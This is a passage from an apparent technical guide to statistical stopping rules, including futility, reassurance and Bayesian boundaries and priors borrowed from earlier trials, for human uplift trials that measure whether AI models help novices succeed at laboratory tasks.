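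The 11% can also be interpreted without a prior, as the share of trials finishing exactly on the significance threshold that would have looked this bad or worse at the halfway point. Ortega-Villa and colleagues call this reverse conditional power. One rule they find attractive stops a trial only when it is 2.5% or less, so the imagined trial would continue.

### What a common rule would do

Many trials stop if conditional power under the current trend falls below 20%. In the imagined trial it is 4%, so the trial would stop. The ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit for uplift is 19.7 points, just below the 20 that the trial was designed to find, but that limit is not adjusted for a second analysis. If the team replaces the multiplier of 1.645 with the Pocock value of 1.875, as it would for any claim made at one of two looks, the limit is 22 points. The trial would therefore stop without having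 ruled out a doubling of the success rate.

The problem is clearer if the AI arm has one more success, for 8 against 6. Conditional power under the trend is then 13%, so the rule still stops the trial, but even the ordinary upper limit is 23 points. If the planned effect is real, the trial at that point has a 51% chance of finding it.

This rule is attractive because, applied once at the halfway point, it would end about 77% of trials of a useless AI system. But it would also end about 15% of trials of a system that doubles the success rate, and 43% of trials of one that raises it from 20% to 30%. If a team initially thought that 10-point uplift and no uplift were equally likely, the probability of the 10-point uplift would still be 36% after the rule stopped the trial.

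The estimate from a stopped trial is also misleading. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020) explain in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* that stopping early for uplift exaggerates the effect and stopping for futility shrinks it. When the true uplift is 20 points, the imagined trials that stop under the 20% rule show an average difference of about 3 points. A result of "3 points, stopped for futility" could therefore come from a trial of a useless system or from an unlucky trial of a dangerous one.

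Stopping for this reason can be a mistake, as happened in the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2. Ortega-Villa and colleagues report that enrolment stopped after an interim analysis found conditional power of 10% under the current trend, below the trial's threshold of 20%. Under the effect the planners had assumed, conditional power was 62%. When the researchers analysed the full data a year later, the drug had a significant benefit (P = 0.0435). Chance was only one possible reason for the reversal, since the interim analysis used the investigators' own assessments of the disease and the final one used a central review. Still, Ortega-Villa and colleagues conclude that the main calculation of conditional power should assume the planned effect, because the observed trend is too variable.

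In the imagined trial, the same 20% threshold is much harder to meet when applied to the planned effect. When 6 people have succeeded without AI, the trial stops only if 5 or fewer have succeeded with it.

Edwards, Walters and Julious tested further options on data from 14 published trials, including the assumption that the true effect lies at the optimistic end of the interim confidence interval. This assumption suits a misuse trial, where the worry is that the AI system is as helpful as the data allow. The team should register its chosen assumption together with the threshold. More than half of the 52 medical trials in the survey by Walter and colleagues had no formal futility rule set in advance.

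### Power lost to futility looks

Each look that allows a trial to stop for futility increases its chance of missing real uplift. One halfway look with the current-trend rule lowers the imagined trial's power from 80% to about 74%. The loss grows with the number of looks, and Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that a trial planned for 80% power has 58% with six equally spaced analyses. With the rule based on the planned effect, one look lowers the imagined trial's power by less than half a percentage point.

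A beta-spending function lets planners fix this loss in advance. It works like the error-spending functions for false positives, except that it rations β, the probability of missing the planned effect. One popular family is

β(t) = β × (1 − e^(−γt)) ÷ (1 − e^(−γ))

where γ sets how early the trial may spend the risk. The planners place the futility boundary so that, if the planned effect is real, the probability of having stopped for futility by time t is β(t). They then enlarge the trial until the total probability of missing the effect is back to β.

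| Spending | Risk of missing the planned effect at the look | Stop if Z is below | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if AI makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (γ = −4) | 2.4% | −0.21 | 65 | 52 |
| Moderate (γ = −2) | 5.4% | 0.18 | 67 | 48 |
| Aggressive (γ = 2) | 14.6% | 0.93 | 82 | 48 |

*One futility look halfway, no early stop for uplift, one-sided 5% level, 80% power, normal approximation.*

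Aggressive spending stops trials of useless systems more often, but the trial has to be so much larger that its average size is no lower than with moderate spending. The result of 7 against 6 (Z = 0.31) would end the trial only under aggressive spending.

#### Binding and non-binding boundaries

A futility boundary also prevents some false positives, because it stops a few trials of useless systems that would otherwise have ended in a significant result. With the current-trend rule, the imagined trial's false-positive rate falls from 5% to about 4.1%. Planners can lower the final threshold from 1.645 to about 1.54, which returns the rate to 5% and recovers some power. The boundary is then binding, because continuing after crossing it would raise the false-positive rate to 6.2%.

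With a non-binding boundary, the final threshold stays at 1.645 and the team can overrule the futility rule without raising the false-positive rate. The FDA draft on adaptive designs recommends non-binding boundaries because a decision to stop usually depends on more than one number. However, a non-binding boundary increases the maximum sample size, as *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) found for trials that measure survival.

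Researchers running an uplift trial have a particular reason to keep the option of continuing. Ortega-Villa and colleagues advise asking whether a null result would be meaningful, as well as whether one is likely. They note that when a treatment is already in wide use, it can be worth finishing a trial just to show that the treatment doesn't work. A model that a company is about to release to millions of people is in a similar position. At 7 against 6, the chance of a significant result may be small, but if the AI system really gives no uplift, finishing the trial with the remaining 64 participants has about an 85% chance of ruling out an increase of 20 points, even with the stricter threshold of 1.875.

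### A separate boundary for reassurance

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* distinguishes stopping for futility from stopping because the data reject the smallest effect of interest. Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, likewise list futility and practical equivalence as separate reasons to stop. A misuse trial can adopt the same distinction by running the reversed test, which asks whether uplift is below the margin Δ, at every look. The statistic is

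Z_R = (Δ − observed difference) ÷ standard error

and the trial stops for reassurance only if Z_R reaches a boundary that keeps the total risk of false reassurance at 5%. With one look halfway, the Pocock boundary is again 1.875.

At the look, the team stops and reports uplift if Z reaches 1.875, stops and reports that uplift is below the margin if Z_R reaches 1.875, and otherwise continues. With 7 successes against 6 and a margin of 20 points, Z_R is 1.68, so the trial continues. With 6 against 6, Z_R would be 2.05 and the team would stop.

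A trial that has crossed neither boundary by the final analysis is inconclusive. The plan needs to name this outcome, or somebody will report it as "no uplift". That mistake is easy to make when a design has only two verdicts. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026), for example, explains that its label "futility" at the last analysis means only a failure to reject the hypothesis of no effect.

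With a maximum of 72 people per arm, a look at 36 and a margin of 20 points, the design performs as follows:

| True success rate with AI (20% without) | Reports uplift | Reports uplift below margin | Inconclusive | Average per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 88% | 7% | 49 |
| 30% | 35% | 36% | 29% | 59 |
| 40% | 80% | 5% | 15% | 53 |

*Normal approximation.*

The Pocock design already needed a maximum of 72 people per arm to look for uplift alone. Adding the reassurance boundary doesn't raise that maximum, and it cuts the average from 71 per arm to 49 if the AI system provides no uplift. In the middle row, where AI raises success from 20% to 30%, either verdict is correct because there is uplift and it is below 20 points, and chance determines which one the team reports. A team that would be alarmed by a 10-point increase needs a smaller margin, which requires more people.

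| Margin | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if AI makes no difference | Average per arm if AI doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 72 | 49 | 53 |
| 15 points | 99 | 73 | 68 |
| 10 points | 222 | 164 | 120 |

*At least 80% power for each verdict, one look halfway.*

The two boundaries don't have to be equally easy to cross. The easier Pocock boundary suits early stops for uplift, since the developer can relax the safeguards later. But a false early reassurance ends the trial that might have corrected it, so the stricter O'Brien–Fleming boundary, 2.37 at the halfway look, suits early stops for reassurance. If the true uplift is exactly 20 points, this change lowers the chance of a false reassurance at that look from 3.0% to 0.9%. However, it increases the average trial size for a system that gives no uplift from 49 people per arm to about 56. The designs that performed best in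 *Joint optimisation* similarly made it fairly easy to stop early for benefit and hard to stop early for futility.

The reversed test can fail when successes are rare. If nobody in either arm has succeeded, the estimated standard error is zero and Z_R is infinite, so Z_R would cross the reassurance boundary for any margin. But after 32 failures in the AI arm, the true success rate with AI could still be as high as 8.9%. A team that expects few successes should calculate the reassurance boundary from the binomial distribution, as it would for uplift, and require a minimum number of successes before applying it.

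PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, raises the question of whether a trial stopped for futility before its staff had learned to deliver the treatment properly. In an uplift trial, the participants also have to learn to use the AI system. If the first wave gets an hour of instruction and the second wave gets a day, a finding of no uplift in the first wave applies to poorly trained users. The team can settle the training in a pilot, or delay the first analysis that could stop the trial for lack of uplift until participants have had realistic practice.

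Some trials will still have to stop for lack of money, time or participants, and a futility rule can help decide when. The registered plan should state that a trial stopped this way counts as inconclusive and that the developer will keep the safeguards it would have used without the trial.

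## Bayesian rules for when to stop

Futility and reassurance boundaries limit how often a design errs over many trials. A Bayesian stopping rule instead uses the probability, given the data so far, that the AI system provides a worrying amount of uplift. This probability is easy to calculate for a trial with two arms and a yes-or-no endpoint. Deciding how high or low it must be before the trial stops is harder, and statisticians disagree about what such a rule guarantees.

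### From success counts to a posterior

The usual model describes each arm's unknown success rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its average is a ÷ (a + b), and a and b work roughly like counts of successes and failures. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f).

Suppose the imagined trial's control arm finishes in two batches of 16, with 3 successes in each. The first batch changes Beta(1, 1) to Beta(4, 14), which serves as the prior for the second batch. The second batch changes it to Beta(7, 27). Analysing all 32 people at once gives the same posterior, so the number of batches doesn't matter. If 14 of the 32 people in the AI arm succeed, that arm's posterior is Beta(15, 19).

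The average success rates are now 20.6% without AI and 44.1% with it, a difference of 23.5 percentage points. The variance of a beta distribution is

ab ÷ [(a + b)² (a + b + 1)]

Adding the two arms' variances and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 10.8 points for the difference. The probability that uplift exceeds some amount m is then approximately

P(uplift > m) ≈ Φ( (average difference − m) ÷ standard deviation )

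With m set to zero, the probability of any uplift at all is about 98%. Thompson's exact 1933 formula, which Sokolova and colleagues reproduce, also gives 98%. The second column of the table shows the less striking interim result of 7 successes against 6.

| Uplift | 14 against 6 | 7 against 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 98% | 62% |
| More than 10 points | 89% | 24% |
| More than 15 points | 78% | 11% |
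| More than 20 points | 63% | 4% |

*Posterior probability after 32 people per arm, flat priors, normal approximation.*

At 14 against 6, the AI system almost certainly helps, but there is more than a one-in-five chance that it helps by less than a 15-point margin. At 7 against 6, an uplift above that margin is unlikely, though not unlikely enough to dismiss. (The 11% happens to match the predictive probability of a significant final result for the same data, but the two are different quantities.)

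Flat priors are less neutral than they look, because they give large effects substantial probability. Sokolova and colleagues point out that a flat prior on each success rate implies a prior for the difference with a standard deviation of about 41 points, far larger than any plausible treatment effect in most fields of medicine. In the imagined trial, this means a 36% chance, before anyone has taken part, that the AI system raises the success rate by more than 15 points. Data from 32 people per arm largely override the prior when a fair number of them succeed.

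They do so less well when successes are rare. If nobody in either arm has succeeded, the probability of an uplift above 15 points falls to about 0.2%, but the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate rises from one in four before the trial to about one in three. A team that sets its margin as a ratio would therefore learn almost nothing from 64 failures about whether AI's effect exceeds that margin.

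### Stopping at a posterior probability

The simplest Bayesian rule stops the trial when the probability of uplift passes a threshold. The team might stop and report uplift if the probability of any uplift exceeds 95%, or stop and report that uplift is below the 15-point margin if the probability of uplift above 15 points falls below 5%. With 14 successes in the AI arm and 6 in the control arm, the trial would stop and report uplift. With 7 and 6, it would continue. If the control arm had 6 successes, the team could report that uplift was below the margin only if the AI arm had 5 or fewer.

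This rule needs only a prior, a margin and the two thresholds, and its result is easy to explain to a decision-maker. With flat priors, however, a posterior probability of 95% corresponds almost exactly to a one-sided P value of 0.05, so two looks raise the risk of a false positive or a false reassurance to about 8%, as they do with ordinary tests.

A team can fix this by raising the threshold. With flat priors, requiring 97% at both looks is nearly the same rule as Pocock's boundary of 1.875. Both rules have a false-positive rate of about 5% and, with 64 people per arm, power of about 76%. The Bayesian version doesn't save any participants in this case. It can save some only if its prior contains real information or its thresholds allow more errors.

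### Stopping at a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor rule needs a prior under each of the two hypotheses it compares. For the imagined trial, suppose both arms share one success rate under "no uplift", with a flat prior. Under "uplift", each arm has its own rate with a flat prior, and the AI arm's rate is higher. The result of 14 against 6 is about 5.4 times as probable under uplift as under no uplift.

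If the team considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, the probability of uplift is now 5.4 ÷ 6.4, or 84%. This is lower than the 98% in the table because it includes a prior probability of one half that the AI system does nothing. The 98% is the probability that the system helps rather than hinders, calculated without giving special weight to the possibility of no effect.

*Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (Wang and Boukai, 2025) reproduces a common scale for interpreting Bayes factors, on which 3.2 to 10 counts as substantial evidence, 10 to 100 as strong and more than 100 as decisive. As with any e-value, limiting false positives to 5% requires a factor of 20. With these flat priors, even the final result the planners hoped for, 26 against 13, gives a Bayes factor of only about 8.8, because under the "uplift" hypothesis the priors put so much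 probability on increases larger than anyone expects.

Vague priors also make it easier to find evidence that an AI system is harmless. At 7 against 6, the flat-prior Bayes factor favours no uplift by about 3.1 to 1. If the team expects any uplift to be around 10 points (a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points and its negative half removed), the same data favour no uplift by only 1.2 to 1. The flat prior gives a larger figure mostly because it puts weight on implausibly large uplifts, which the data contradict. In a misuse trial, the prior under "uplift" should therefore concentrate on the smallest increases that would matter.

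The 5% guarantee against false positives holds at every look if "no uplift" fully determines the probability of the data. In the model above it doesn't, because the success rate shared by people with and without AI is unknown. The guarantee therefore holds on average over the prior for that rate, but at a particular rate the chance of a false positive can exceed 5%.

Wang and Boukai's method avoids this problem by counting only the people who have the event of interest, a side effect in their case and a success here. If each participant had an equal chance of entering either arm and AI makes no difference, each success is equally likely to come from either arm, whatever the success rate. For 14 successes against 6, this gives a Bayes factor of about 2.5 with a flat prior on the AI arm's share of the successes. This is lower than 5.4 partly because the method ignores the failures, which carry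 useful information when success is common but very little when it is rare.

Wang and Boukai also describe a modified test with two cut-offs and a "no-decision region" between them, which corresponds to the inconclusive verdict in a trial with a reassurance boundary.

A trial can also stop when a low Bayes factor makes uplift seem unlikely, but the protection against false reassurance is weaker. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that stopping at a factor of 0.2 misses at most 20% of real effects on average over the prior. The miss rate for a particular small effect can be higher. The bound also doesn't cover trials that reach their maximum size without crossing either threshold.

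### Stopping at a target precision

A precision rule stops the trial when the credible interval is narrow enough, wherever its centre is. It is useful when the team wants an estimate that others can use and doesn't need an immediate decision. Because the rule doesn't depend directly on which arm is ahead, stopping early exaggerates the uplift much less than it does under a rule that stops when the difference is large.

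Estimating uplift precisely takes many participants when the endpoint is success or failure. With 32 people per arm, the 95% credible interval for uplift is 42 points wide if 14 people succeed in one arm and 6 in the other, and 39 points wide if the counts are 7 and 6. If the true success rates are 20% and 40%, narrowing the interval to 20 points takes about 154 people per arm. Even then, the team might not learn whether uplift is above a 15-point margin, because an interval from 5 to 25 points would meet the target.

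The rule can also stop a trial far too early when successes are rare, because a beta distribution narrows quickly near zero. If nobody has succeeded after 32 people per arm, the interval is only about 17 points wide. A trial with a 20-point target would have stopped by then, with very little evidence about what a capable user could do.

### Weighing another batch against its cost

A decision-theoretic rule stops the trial when more data would not improve the decision enough to justify the cost and delay. Suppose, for illustration, that we assign a loss of 1 unit to keeping strict safeguards on a model with uplift below 15 points, and a loss of 10 units to relaxing them on a model with uplift above 15 points.

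At 7 successes against 6, the probability of uplift above 15 points is 11%. The expected loss is about 1.1 from relaxing the safeguards and 0.89 from keeping them, so a team that had to decide now would keep them. It could instead test another 32 people per arm. To value this second batch, the team works out the better decision after each possible result and averages the expected losses, which gives about 0.43. The second batch is therefore worth 0.89 − 0.43, or 0.46 units, and the team should run it if the combined loss from the money spent and the delay is less than that.

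At 14 against 6, keeping the safeguards has an expected loss of about 0.22 units. The second batch would change that decision less than 1% of the time and is worth less than 0.01 units, so the trial should stop.

When more than one batch is left, the value of continuing depends on later choices to stop or continue. Backward induction handles this by working back from the end of the trial. The team lists every possible pair of success counts at the maximum sample size and records the loss from the best decision for each. It then moves back one step and compares the loss from deciding immediately with the cost of one more step plus the average loss from what follows. The team repeats this back to the start of the trial to get a complete table of when to stop.

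The averages come from the beta-binomial model. With flat priors, the probability that the next person in an arm succeeds is (1 + s) ÷ (2 + n), where s is the number of successes among the n people so far. With 7 successes in the AI arm and 6 in the other, the probabilities are 24% and 21%. If people join in pairs, one per arm, each state has only four possible next states. Sokolova and colleagues calculate that a trial of up to 200 pairs needs about 2.7 million such comparisons, which takes a computer less than a second.

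Their simulations show how strongly the result depends on the stated costs. In one, the treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 55%, and the design could declare the treatment better only if the posterior probability that it was better exceeded 97.5%. The optimal rule used an average of 14 people per arm, compared with 100 for a fixed design, but it declared the treatment better only 18% of the time, compared with 95% for the fixed design. The rule was designed to choose the better-looking arm at the lowest cost, not to gather strong evidence.

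When Sokolova and colleagues rewarded only choices supported by that level of evidence, power rose to 70% with 24 people per arm. Lowering the cost per pair raised power to 81% with 29 people per arm. The false-positive rate in these versions was 12% to 14%, so much of the reduction in sample size came from accepting a higher risk of false positives.

Schultzberg and Frånberg examine another rule of this type, which is popular for testing websites. It stops a test when the expected loss from choosing the leading version is small enough. In their simulation, about 50% of tests of a useless new version ended with the conclusion that it was better. That error rate is acceptable if a mistake does no harm, as when a company chooses between two equally good button colours. In a misuse trial, a false alarm can restrict legitimate research and false reassurance can be far worse, so a team must include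 both harms in the expected loss.

The table applies one version of each rule to the two interim results.

| Rule | 14 against 6 | 7 against 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any uplift above 97%, or of more than 15 points below 5% | Stop (98% for any uplift) | Continue (62% and 11%) |
| Bayes factor of at least 20, or at most 0.2 | Continue (5.4) | Continue (0.32) |
| 95% credible interval narrower than 20 points | Continue (42 points) | Continue (39 points) |
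| Next batch worth less than it costs | Stop (worth under 0.01) | Continue if the batch costs less than 0.46 |

### The dispute over optional stopping

Many Bayesians argue that researchers may look at the data as often as they like, because the posterior doesn't depend on the reason for stopping. A posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under each possible success rate, then rescaled so that it adds up to 1. If the decision to stop depends only on the data already seen, then the chance of stopping, given those data, is the same for every possible success rate. Including it multiplies everything by the same number, which the rescaling removes.

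A 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, is a standard example. Sokolova and colleagues describe how the trial favoured whichever treatment had done better so far when assigning newborns. All eleven who received ECMO survived, and the only one who received conventional treatment died. The P value depends on whether the researchers had planned to stop after twelve babies or after the first death under conventional treatment. With flat priors, the posterior probability that ECMO is better is 98.9% under either plan.

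Rouder tested the same idea by simulation in 2014. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) reports that he simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect drawn at random from the prior. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of, say, 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other, so the odds were correct despite the repeated looks. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this property, called calibration, as a theorem, but notes that it requires priors that do not depend on when the trial stops.

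Critics reply that repeated looks at the data still produce more false positives. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated tests of a change with no effect, looking after every 50 people per arm up to 5,000. With a flat prior on the effect, stopping when the posterior probability of improvement passed 95% gave a false positive 30.3% of the time. Repeating an ordinary significance test gave exactly the same rate, because the two rules are algebraically identical.

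Both results are correct because they count different things. A false-positive rate is the share of useless systems for which a trial reports uplift. Calibration concerns the share of reported uplifts that are real when true effects follow the prior. Under a flat prior on the effect, harmful systems are as common as helpful ones, and almost no systems have zero effect. A 95% posterior can therefore be right 95% of the time under that prior and still mislead a team that mostly tests useless systems.

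Suppose 1,000 teams run the imagined trial, and AI raises the success rate by 20 points in 100 of the trials and does nothing in the other 900. Each team reports uplift when its flat-prior posterior probability exceeds 95%. With a single analysis at the end, about 80 reports are correct and 45 are false, so 64% are correct. With a second look halfway, about 83 are correct and 72 are false, so 54% are correct. The extra look makes the reports less reliable, but the main problem is that the flat prior does not reflect how often AI does nothing. A team whose prior reflected the 900 trials with no effect would need much stronger evidence to report uplift, and its stated probabilities would be correct at any number of looks.

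de Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs, to the point of being willing to bet on it, can claim to handle optional stopping fully. Most researchers choose a default prior for convenience. Some defaults don't add up to a finite total, so nobody can draw effects from them to repeat Rouder's simulation. Others depend on the design of the experiment, so they change if the researchers decide to collect more data. Even with a proper prior, calibration is only an average over that prior and can fail badly for one particular effect size.

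The same caution applies to estimates. If the prior is right, the posterior average needs no correction after an early stop, because the prior pulls extreme results towards plausible values. Flat priors barely do this. At 14 against 6, they lower the observed uplift only from 25 points to 23.5, even though trials that stop at this look overstate a true 20-point uplift by about 10 points on average.

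A regulator has to judge many trials and may not share a company's prior, so regulators ask how a Bayesian design performs in simulation. Sokolova and colleagues summarise the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance as requiring companies to fix their success criteria in advance, justify the prior, test how much the conclusion depends on it, and simulate the design's operating characteristics, including its false-positive rate. They read the draft as allowing trials to be judged on posterior probabilities alone if the company and the agency agree on the prior and the costs beforehand, but they know of no approved application that has relied only on this route.

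To simulate an uplift trial, the team chooses a pair of true success rates, such as 20% in both arms, generates 10,000 trials, applies the stopping rule to each and counts the verdicts. It repeats this for uplift equal to the margin, for the effect it fears most, and for a much lower success rate without AI. The simulations take minutes and let a sceptic who rejects the prior judge the design.

### How the methods compare in A/B tests

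In an A/B test, a company randomly shows its users one of two versions of a product and compares how they respond. In August 2026, Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on experiments at Spotify, published a comparison of sequential methods for these tests. They simulated 5,000 tests with up to 1,000 people per arm and a true improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. They ran the group sequential test with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and 14 looks at the data, and computed the Bayes factor and the confidence sequence after every pair of observations.

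| Method | False positives | Power | Average per arm if it stopped early | Average per arm, all tests | Typical error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential | 5.1% | 99.6% | 430 | 432 | 0.077 |
| Confidence sequence | 1.3% | 95.5% | 392 | 419 | 0.132 |
| Bayes factor | 1.1% | 94.1% | 405 | 440 | 0.055 |

*Sample sizes are for tests with a real improvement. The error is the square root of the published mean squared error among tests that stopped, in standard deviations. The "all tests" column adds those that reached 1,000 people per arm without a result.*

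The published averages leave out tests that never crossed a boundary, which makes the Bayes factor look faster than the group sequential test. Including those tests removes the advantage. The Bayes factor detects strong effects quickly, but its threshold for the test statistic rises slowly as data accumulate, whereas the O'Brien–Fleming threshold falls. A test with a weaker signal may therefore never reach the Bayes factor's threshold.

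The power figures aren't directly comparable, because the Bayes factor and the confidence sequence also produced far fewer false positives. Their power is lower partly because they allow unlimited looks at the data, which an uplift trial with one interim look doesn't need.

The Bayes factor method had the most accurate estimates because it reported the posterior average, while the other two methods reported the raw difference. The posterior average pulls large estimates towards zero, and this correction doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Schultzberg and Frånberg note that researchers could also apply it after a group sequential test. An uplift trial could therefore stop at a Pocock boundary and still report a Bayesian estimate.

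### Why savings on model runs do not carry over to people

Precision rules can greatly reduce the testing needed when a model works alone. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a tool that the UK AI Security Institute released in August 2026. Evaluators often run a model several times on each question because its answers vary. With optstop, they stop repeating a question once its credible interval is narrow enough, and stop the whole test once the overall score is precise enough. The tool can also end the test if an interval stops getting narrower.

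Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions and 10 runs per question. He completed all of the roughly 2,000 runs planned for each combination and recorded where the tool would have stopped. The target was a 97% credible interval no more than 5 points wide. The tool would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full results by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

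These savings come from one configuration, and shorter tests have fewer questions to cut. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In a separate simulation, the tool's nominal 94% intervals for right-or-wrong answers contained the true value about 80% of the time. The method also requires questions in random order, since a test that starts with the easy ones could stop before reaching the hard ones.

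The tool is deliberately slow to stop when a model almost never succeeds. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simplified version with a flat prior, a model that fails every time would reach the ordinary 5-point target after 68 runs, but the stricter rule requires 348. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 50% chance of failing 68 times in a row, but only a 3% chance of failing 348 times in a row. The main validation never triggered the stricter rule because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested the rule separately.

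Optstop would save much less in a trial with people, because most of the runs it removes are repetitions or extra questions beyond what the estimate needs, and an uplift trial rarely has a surplus of either. A model can attempt the same question ten times without remembering earlier attempts, whereas a person who repeats a laboratory task has learned from the first attempt. Uplift is also the difference between two success rates. If both arms vary about equally, measuring that difference as precisely as a single rate takes twice as many people in each arm, or four times as many in total. With true rates of 20% and 40%, optstop's 5-point target would require about 3,000 people per arm.

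Savings also depend on the type of score. In Pilditch's tests, they averaged 95% with continuous scores and 73% with right-or-wrong answers, because each continuous score carried more information. An uplift trial that records only whether each person completes the task has the less informative type of score. Recording each person's furthest step, as in the Active Site trial, would supply more information.

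## Building a prior from trials of earlier models

Bayesian stopping rules don't reduce the number of participants a trial needs when the prior is flat, but an informative prior can, because it counts evidence from earlier trials towards the new one. Medical trials already do this. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, which prevents repeat gut infections with *C. difficile*, after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier placebo-controlled study.

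An uplift team could borrow from trials of earlier AI models in the same way. But if the old results no longer hold, borrowing from them could pull the new estimate too close to them. In a misuse trial, that could make a dangerous model look as harmless as its predecessor.

### Control rates and uplift

From an earlier trial, a team can borrow either the control rate, meaning the success rate of people without AI, or the uplift. Borrowing the control rate is usually safer. Search engines and textbooks change more slowly than AI models, so last year's control arm may still show what novices can do without AI. Everything the team learns about the new model then comes from the new AI arm. Borrowing the uplift assumes that the new model helps about as much as the old one, which is what the trial is supposed to test. Medical devices pose a similar problem. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory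 clinical trials in the regulatory setting* notes that results can vary substantially from one generation of a device to the next.

The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods reverses this ranking, saying that borrowing from randomised comparisons typically needs fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing historical control data. If the new participants are more capable than the old ones, both arms do better and much of the change cancels out of the comparison. If only the control rate is borrowed, the estimated uplift includes part of the difference between the two groups of participants.

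The FDA's ranking makes sense when both trials test the same drug. In an uplift trial the AI system has changed, and that is usually the bigger problem. But the FDA's reasoning is still a good reason to borrow control data only from trials with the same task, scoring and recruitment. Control rates can be hard to predict even with a careful pilot, as Active Site's planners found with molecular cloning.

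### Counting earlier participants at a discount

The simplest way to borrow is the power prior, which counts each earlier participant as a fraction of a new one:

prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)^δ × initial prior

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the control arm's success rate, and δ is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the earlier data, and a weight of 1 counts old and new participants equally. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which applies the method to two cancer trials, explains that a weight above 1 generally makes no sense because it would count old data more than new data.

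For success counts, if the initial prior is Beta(a, b) and the earlier trial had s successes and f failures, the power prior is Beta(a + δs, b + δf). If 20 of 100 earlier control participants succeeded and the team chooses a weight δ of one quarter, the earlier data count as 5 successes and 20 failures. The prior then carries about as much information as data from 25 participants, a number called its effective sample size.

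The imagined trial needs 64 people in its control arm. It could recruit 39 and borrow the equivalent of the other 25, which reduces the whole trial from 128 people to 103. If the true success rate without AI is still 20%, the smaller trial has about 83% power. The same trial without borrowing would have about 73%.

The results are different if the control rate has changed since the earlier trial:

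| True success rate without AI | False positive if AI gives no uplift | Power if AI adds 20 points | False reassurance if AI adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 75% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | 83% | 4% |
| 30% | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 40% | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

*39 new control participants plus the equivalent of 25 earlier ones, 64 people in the AI arm, a margin of 20 points, nominal one-sided 5% levels, normal approximation.*

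If the control arm's true rate has risen to 30%, the borrowed data pull its estimate down to about 26%, so an AI system that gives no uplift appears to give 4 points. If the true rate has fallen to 10%, the estimate is about 14%, and a real uplift of 20 points looks like 16. The second error is more worrying in a misuse trial, and it could easily happen if the earlier participants were biology students and the new ones are not.

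The team can reduce this risk if it has data on each earlier participant. In its draft, the FDA also prefers such data to summary figures. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* compares methods that adjust for differences between earlier and later participants. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that people in the control arm with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). A later trial could use the same reasoning test and adjust for the scores.

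Few control participants are available to borrow so far. Active Site's control arm had 76 people, who would count as 19 at a quarter weight. Ruling out a doubling on a task that few novices finish takes hundreds of people per arm, so 19 more would make little difference.

### Borrowing the uplift

Risk ratios are easiest to combine on a logarithmic scale, where their uncertainty is closer to a normal distribution. If x₁ of n₁ people succeed in the control arm and x₂ of n₂ in the AI arm, the standard error of the log risk ratio is approximately

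√(1/x₂ − 1/n₂ + 1/x₁ − 1/n₁)

This example uses Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, as the prior. On the log scale, the estimate is 0.351, and the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.323. The new trial's halfway result is 14 successes among 32 people with AI and 6 among 32 without it. This gives a risk ratio of 2.33, or 0.847 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.419.

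This example only illustrates the arithmetic. The new trial is hypothetical, and Active Site's estimate is for a typical laboratory task performed with mid-2025 models. A real team would need to show that its own task was similar enough.

Each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. To discount the earlier estimate, the team divides its variance by the weight δ, as *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* explains. The combined estimate is

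(δm₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (δ/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

where m₀ and s₀ are the earlier log risk ratio and its standard deviation, and m₁ and s₁ are the new ones. Its standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the part after the division sign.

| Weight on earlier evidence | Estimated risk ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that the ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.03–5.30 | 64% |
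| One quarter | 2.01 | 1.01–4.01 | 51% |
| Full | 1.71 | 1.04–2.82 | 27% |

The probability of any uplift is about 98% in every row. Borrowing lowers the estimate but makes it more precise, and for this question the two effects roughly cancel. The probability of a doubling depends much more on the weight. A team that would tighten safeguards if a doubling were more likely than not would do so with no borrowing and at a quarter weight, where the probability is barely above 50%, but not at full weight.

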